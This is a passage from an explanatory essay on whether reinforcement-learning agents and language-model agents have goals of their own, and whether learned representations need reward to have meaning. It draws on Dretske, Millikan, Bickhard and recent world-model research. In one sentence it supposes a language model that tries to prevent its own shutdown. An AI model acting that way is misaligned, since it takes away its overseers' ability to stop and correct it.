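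Sutton's other complaint is that language models stop learning once they are in use, and he repeats it in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed mentions the coding tool Cursor as a partial exception, because it updates some of its models with data from many users at once. Stopping learning seriously limits what a model can learn from its own experience, but it isn't a reason to deny that the model has goals, since a person who can't form new memories can still want things.

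*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* summarises a November 2025 interview in which Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that emotions work something like a value function because they signal whether a person is doing well or badly. His example was a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he made poor decisions and could take hours to choose a pair of socks.

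The case suggests that people must evaluate options quickly to choose well. It is weaker evidence that they need such evaluation to have goals, since the man apparently still wanted to put on socks. Brain damage also rarely affects emotion alone, so his trouble with decisions may have had other causes. The comparison also combines two kinds of evaluation, because a value function is learned, whereas emotions such as fear are partly innate. Language models trained with GRPO learn to solve long problems without a separate value function, although they need a reward.

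### Four machines

The accounts differ on which of these systems have goals of their own: a thermostat, a TD agent that plays a board game, a robot that must recharge, and a language model that works as an agent.

| Question | Thermostat | TD agent | Recharging robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it steer towards an outcome? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did reward teach it what its actions lead to? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained by reinforcement learning on tasks |
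| Does reward still drive its learning? | No | Yes, until training stops | Yes, if it keeps learning | Usually not after release |
| Must it act to keep existing? | No | No | Only in part | No |

The thermostat has an unlearned standard, the temperature on its dial, and one could describe it as maximising a reward for staying close to that temperature. But it has only one response, and if the heater breaks it keeps switching the heater on. The TD agent can find many routes to a win, and on Butlin's account it is an agent. Schroeder and Arpaly's theory is harder to apply, because it requires the desired outcome to act as a reward through the agent's own representation of it. In many programs the reward is a number that arrives from outside, and nothing in the agent represents winning.

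The recharging robot comes closest to the enactive standard. If it tracks its battery level and returns to charge before it runs out, it has something like Di Paolo's adaptivity. But a robot with a flat battery is still intact, and someone can recharge it a year later, whereas nobody can revive an animal that has starved. The robot also doesn't build or repair its own parts. Its reward may not match its need, as the example of the dead charger showed. A homeostatic reward for actual charge would correct this mismatch, but the robot would still depend on people to maintain it.

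The language-model agent gets its goals from two sources. The user's instruction sets a task that lasts as long as the conversation, while training leaves dispositions in the weights that affect how the model carries out every task. If training by reward is enough for agency, as Butlin argues, these dispositions can make the model an agent even after the reward stops. The end of learning matters more on Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, because it is unclear what it would mean for an outcome to act as a reward in a system that no longer learns from rewards.

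By the enactive standard, the model's goals are not its own, because its weights remain on a disk whether it succeeds or fails. This would be true even of a model that tried to prevent its own shutdown. Such a model would have survival as a goal, but unlike a bacterium, it would not have to do anything to keep existing.

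## Do representations need a value system to have meaning?

Even a machine whose goals are not its own has internal states that seem to stand for things. The charging robot's network, for example, might contain a unit that is active whenever a charger is in view. Whether the robot needed reward to learn this state is a separate question from whether the state is about chargers. If it is about chargers, it is wrong when a white radiator activates it. Matching something in the world is not enough to make a state capable of being wrong. The number of rings in a tree matches its age, but a tree that grows an extra ring in an unusual summer has not made a mistake.

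### How reward selects what to represent

A camera delivers far more detail than a robot needs, and reinforcement learning theory has an exact test for what the robot can ignore. Two states are equivalent, or bisimilar, if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. An agent can merge such states without losing any reward. The test must include later states because a corridor to a charger and a dead end can both yield a reward of 0 now, though only the corridor leads to the charger.

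Suppose the robot faces a door that is open or closed, in a wall that is red or blue. Driving through an open door takes it to a good charger, for a reward of 1, and driving at a closed door earns 0. Turning round takes it to a weak charger, for a reward of 0.6. The trial ends after either action. The wall's colour doesn't affect the outcomes or rewards, so the four states reduce to two, open and closed.

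Now someone removes the chargers behind the blue walls. If both colours are equally common, going through an open door is worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that has merged the colours does best to turn round every time, which earns 0.6. A robot that had kept the colours separate would go through the red doors and turn round at the blue ones, earning 0.8 on average. Training the critic for longer can't raise the first robot's average to 0.8, because the critic never receives the colour. The robot has to learn a new representation from its camera images.

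If every reward is 0, all states pass the test, and the agent could merge the whole building into a single state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a milder form of this problem. When rewards are rare or nearly constant, early experience can make different states look equivalent, and the agent merges them by mistake.

Exact equivalence is rare in practice, so researchers often measure how far apart two states are. They add the difference in reward to the discounted difference between the states that follow. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) uses this distance to train a network that places similar states close together, which makes it less sensitive to irrelevant detail. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves a limit on what merging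 can cost:

error in value ≤ (learning error + merging error) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the merging error is 0.1 and no learning error remains, the agent's values are off by at most 1. Rosas proposes that an agent should start with coarse categories and refine them once the learning error is as small as the merging error. Infants seem to learn to walk in a similar way, first learning to stay upright and reach a caregiver.

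### Learning without reward

Prediction is another way to decide what to keep. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of each video from the rest. The network predicts an internal representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of robot video, to predict how an arm's movements would change the scene.

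In two laboratories that were new to it, the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects without any reward or training on those tasks. The researchers gave it images of the results they wanted, and it searched for actions that it predicted would produce them.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to predict its next internal state from its current state and an action. A model trained only to do this can make prediction trivial by giving every image the same internal state, much as Samuel's checkers program could have given every position the same score. A second training term prevents this by spreading the states out. Simple probes could then recover physical quantities from the states. To plan, the model predicts the results of many action sequences and picks the one that ends closest to the internal state of a goal image. A person supplies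 this image after training.

Both systems need a goal to choose actions but not to learn the representation. People's interests may still have shaped the representation, since people chose what to film and which robot movements to record.

Learning to predict also has weaknesses as preparation for action. According to *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), a model can predict well without encoding which goals its planner can reach. For example, it might have similar internal states for two places on either side of a wall, even though they are a long drive apart.

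Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a task in which prediction discards what the agent needs. Each image contains a small patch that randomly takes one of two values on every step, against a background that changes predictably. The agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch. Because the patch is unpredictable, encoding it does not help a network that only predicts its own future states. Pendharkar then tested how well a simple classifier could read the patch from each network's internal state, where guessing would be right half the time.

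| What the network learned from | Accuracy in reading the patch |
|---|---|
| Predicting its next internal state | 51% |
| The same, with the agent's actions as an extra input | 52% |
| Predicting its next internal state, with reward added | 100% |
| Reconstructing the pixels of the image | 100% |

Making the internal state 64 times larger raised the accuracy of the first method only to 56 per cent. Adding reward on 2 per cent of steps raised it to 77 per cent. Pendharkar used tiny artificial worlds to show that this failure can happen, but did not show how common it is.

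Reconstructing the pixels worked as well as reward did. But it kept everything, including features that had no effect on reward, which the network trained with reward dropped. Reward therefore gives a more compact representation, but it may discard something that matters later, such as the colour of the walls.

### A curious robot

Luciw, Kompella and colleagues (2013), in *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations*, rewarded learning itself. Their humanoid robot, an iCub, moved its arm at random until it hit an object, which was a cup that toppled over in one setting and something that rolled away in different directions in the other. From the camera images the robot learned "slow features", quantities that vary as slowly as possible without being constant. The arm moved all the time but the object changed only when hit, so the features came to encode whether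 the object had been displaced.

The robot's reward was learning progress, measured by how much its error in modelling these features fell. This reward determined only whether the robot stayed with its current object or switched to the other. In 14 of 15 runs, the robot learned about the cup, the easier of the two objects, first. In a simulation with three learnable signals and one too irregular to learn, the system learned the easiest signal first in all 25 runs and the other two in the expected order in 18.

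Luciw and colleagues call the reward essential because a robot that switched objects at random would not stay with one long enough to learn anything. This is plausible for their design, but they report no run without the reward, and a timer that kept the robot with each object long enough might have worked too. The reward also plays no part in the rule for learning features, whereas the value signal in Darwin V directly changed how the robot responded to the sight of blocks. Luciw and colleagues' experiment supports using reward to choose what to study next. V-JEPA 2 did not have to make that choice because people had already selected its videos.

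### What makes a state wrong

None of these results settles whether a learned state is about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for mistakes. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or paper, and the person has made no mistake. A better theory has to specify which of a state's causes it represents.

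Barandiaran argues that meaning depends on value systems, "the intrinsic evaluative mechanisms of a cognitive agent", and not on how an observer interprets the agent's states. In his view, these mechanisms developed because they help the agent maintain itself. This would explain why an error matters to the agent. But a state might also be wrong by another standard, and three well-known accounts of meaning each propose one.

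### States that learning recruits

On Fred Dretske's account, a state indicates a charger if, under certain background conditions, it never occurs without one. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts, because squirrels would ring them too. Indication can't be false, because a state that occurs without a charger does not indicate one. To allow for error, Dretske proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

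Learning can supply this function. Suppose a rat has an internal state that indicates that a light is on, and pressing a bar delivers food only when the light is on. Because the state indicates the light, the food strengthens the link from the state to pressing. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light. If a reflection later triggers the state and the rat presses the bar, the rat has misrepresented its situation.

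Dretske saw that the function can be ambiguous. Some ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free surroundings contain tiny magnets, which guide them north and down into sediment without oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

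Dretske first argued that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with a definite meaning. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so there is always a final list of the signs the creature used, and its states could have been about that list. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having meaning, but kept it for the kind of meaning that explains behaviour.

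Innate value is important in Dretske's account but not essential. The rat learns from food, an innate reward, but a reward it had learned to value could recruit the state too. Evolution can also give states their functions without the animal receiving any reward signal.

### Meaning from past success

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning by how the signal is used. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and others, the "consumers", respond to it. The call's meaning depends on when their response would help them survive.

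A frog darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's account, the visual state that triggers this means "frog food", because the response helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. The state can be wrong much of the time and still have this meaning, as long as it was right often enough to be useful. Dretske's strict definition instead requires that a state never occur without its object while learning or evolution is giving the state its function.

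Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's account with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state means that predators are absent and does not represent red at all. Pietroski finds this implausible, because the kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag surrounded by predators. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the state this meaning.

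The dispute depends on the difference between reward and fitness. The kimu find red rewarding, but safety makes them fitter, and on Millikan's account the state gets its meaning from that fitness benefit. Her account therefore requires a history of selection but no innate reward, and it follows selection when reward and selection would give the state different meanings.

The cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, rejects the view that function depends on history. He uses a thought experiment, which Millikan also discusses, about a lion that suddenly comes into existence as an exact copy of a lion in a zoo. The new lion has no ancestors, so on a historical account its heart has no function, although it pumps blood just as well. Bickhard concludes that function in this sense makes no difference to what an animal does. A defender of the historical account can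 reply that history matters in other cases too, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery.

The thought experiment is less far-fetched for software. If an engineer copies a trained network into a second robot, the copy exists because of the original's training, so it can plausibly inherit the original's functions. A network that got the same weights from a random number generator could not inherit those functions, because its weights did not come from that training.

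### Errors that the agent can detect

Bickhard's account requires that an agent be able, at least in principle, to detect its own errors. In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, he argues that no other account of representation is even meant to meet this requirement. An agent can't check its representation of a desk just by comparing it with the desk, because the comparison requires representing the desk again.

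In *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents*, Bickhard proposes that representation begins with anticipation. An agent anticipates that an action will produce a certain internal outcome, such as a feeling of pressure in the hand. If the outcome doesn't occur, the agent can detect this without representing the outside world. The anticipation is about the external conditions needed for it to come true.

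More complex representations combine many anticipations. A child who sees a toy block can expect to be able to turn, drop or chew it, and doing one of these leaves the others possible. All three also remain possible after a night in the toy box, but not after someone burns the block.

To choose between actions, the agent needs some outcomes to count as better than others. Bickhard says a simple built-in test is enough, such as whether blood sugar has crossed a threshold. This is a very modest form of innate evaluation, and it doesn't have to guide learning. His account doesn't require a history of selection, because it depends on how the agent works now.

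Bickhard (2009), however, grounds all standards of success in self-maintenance, as the enactive account grounds goals. On this version, it is less clear that a robot whose actions do nothing to maintain itself can represent anything, even if it can detect when its anticipations fail.

### One network before and after reward

Suppose engineers train a network only to predict the next image from cameras in a building, and one of its units is active whenever a charger is in view. They then freeze the network and build it into the charging robot, which learns from its contact reward to drive forward when the unit is active. Later the robot moves to a building with white radiators. When one of them activates the unit, the robot drives into the radiator.

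| Account | Network that only predicts images | Same network in the reward-trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The unit indicates chargers but does not represent them | The unit represents chargers, because learning recruited it to control movement |
| Millikan | The unit represents something only if training counts as selection | The unit represents whatever made driving forward successful |
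| Bickhard | The unit represents nothing, because the network neither acts nor checks the results | The unit helps to represent chargers if the robot anticipates contact and can detect its absence |

On Dretske's account, reward gives the unit a meaning without changing any weights in the image network, so driving into the radiator counts as an error. But in the first building the unit indicated white boxes as reliably as chargers, so its function is as ambiguous as that of the bacteria's magnets. The agent that ran past the coin posed a similar problem, because its training was consistent with two goals.

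Millikan's account can rule out "white box" as the unit's meaning, because a white box brought the robot no reward unless it closed the contact switch. On this account, the unit means something like "contact available here". Oddly, this implies that the robot makes no error when it drives to a dead charger, since its training rewarded only contact.

Whether the unit meant anything before the robot used it depends on how broadly one defines selection. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. On that view, training a network to predict might qualify, and the unit could have had meaning without any reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have not agreed on how far to extend the idea. The engineers' intentions can't answer this question, because these theories try to explain meaning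 without assuming that someone already means something.

Bickhard's account of representation does not require reward. While the network learns to predict images, a training program measures its errors, but the network does not choose actions or respond to those errors once training ends. A robot that drives forward whenever the unit is active doesn't anticipate anything either. A robot with an adaptive critic comes closer to meeting his criterion, because the missing reward at the radiator produces a negative TD error, which the robot can use to change its behaviour. A robot without reward could do equally well by predicting what its contact sensor will read and trying something else when the prediction fails. The light-seeking robot had no such check on its estimate of its own success, whose meaning depended on how the robot moved.

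The accounts also disagree about what happens if the engineers remove the critic after training and leave the robot no other way to detect a failed contact. On Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, the unit keeps the meaning it acquired through its history. Bickhard's account implies that the unit no longer represents anything for the robot, because the robot can no longer detect that it was wrong about the radiator.
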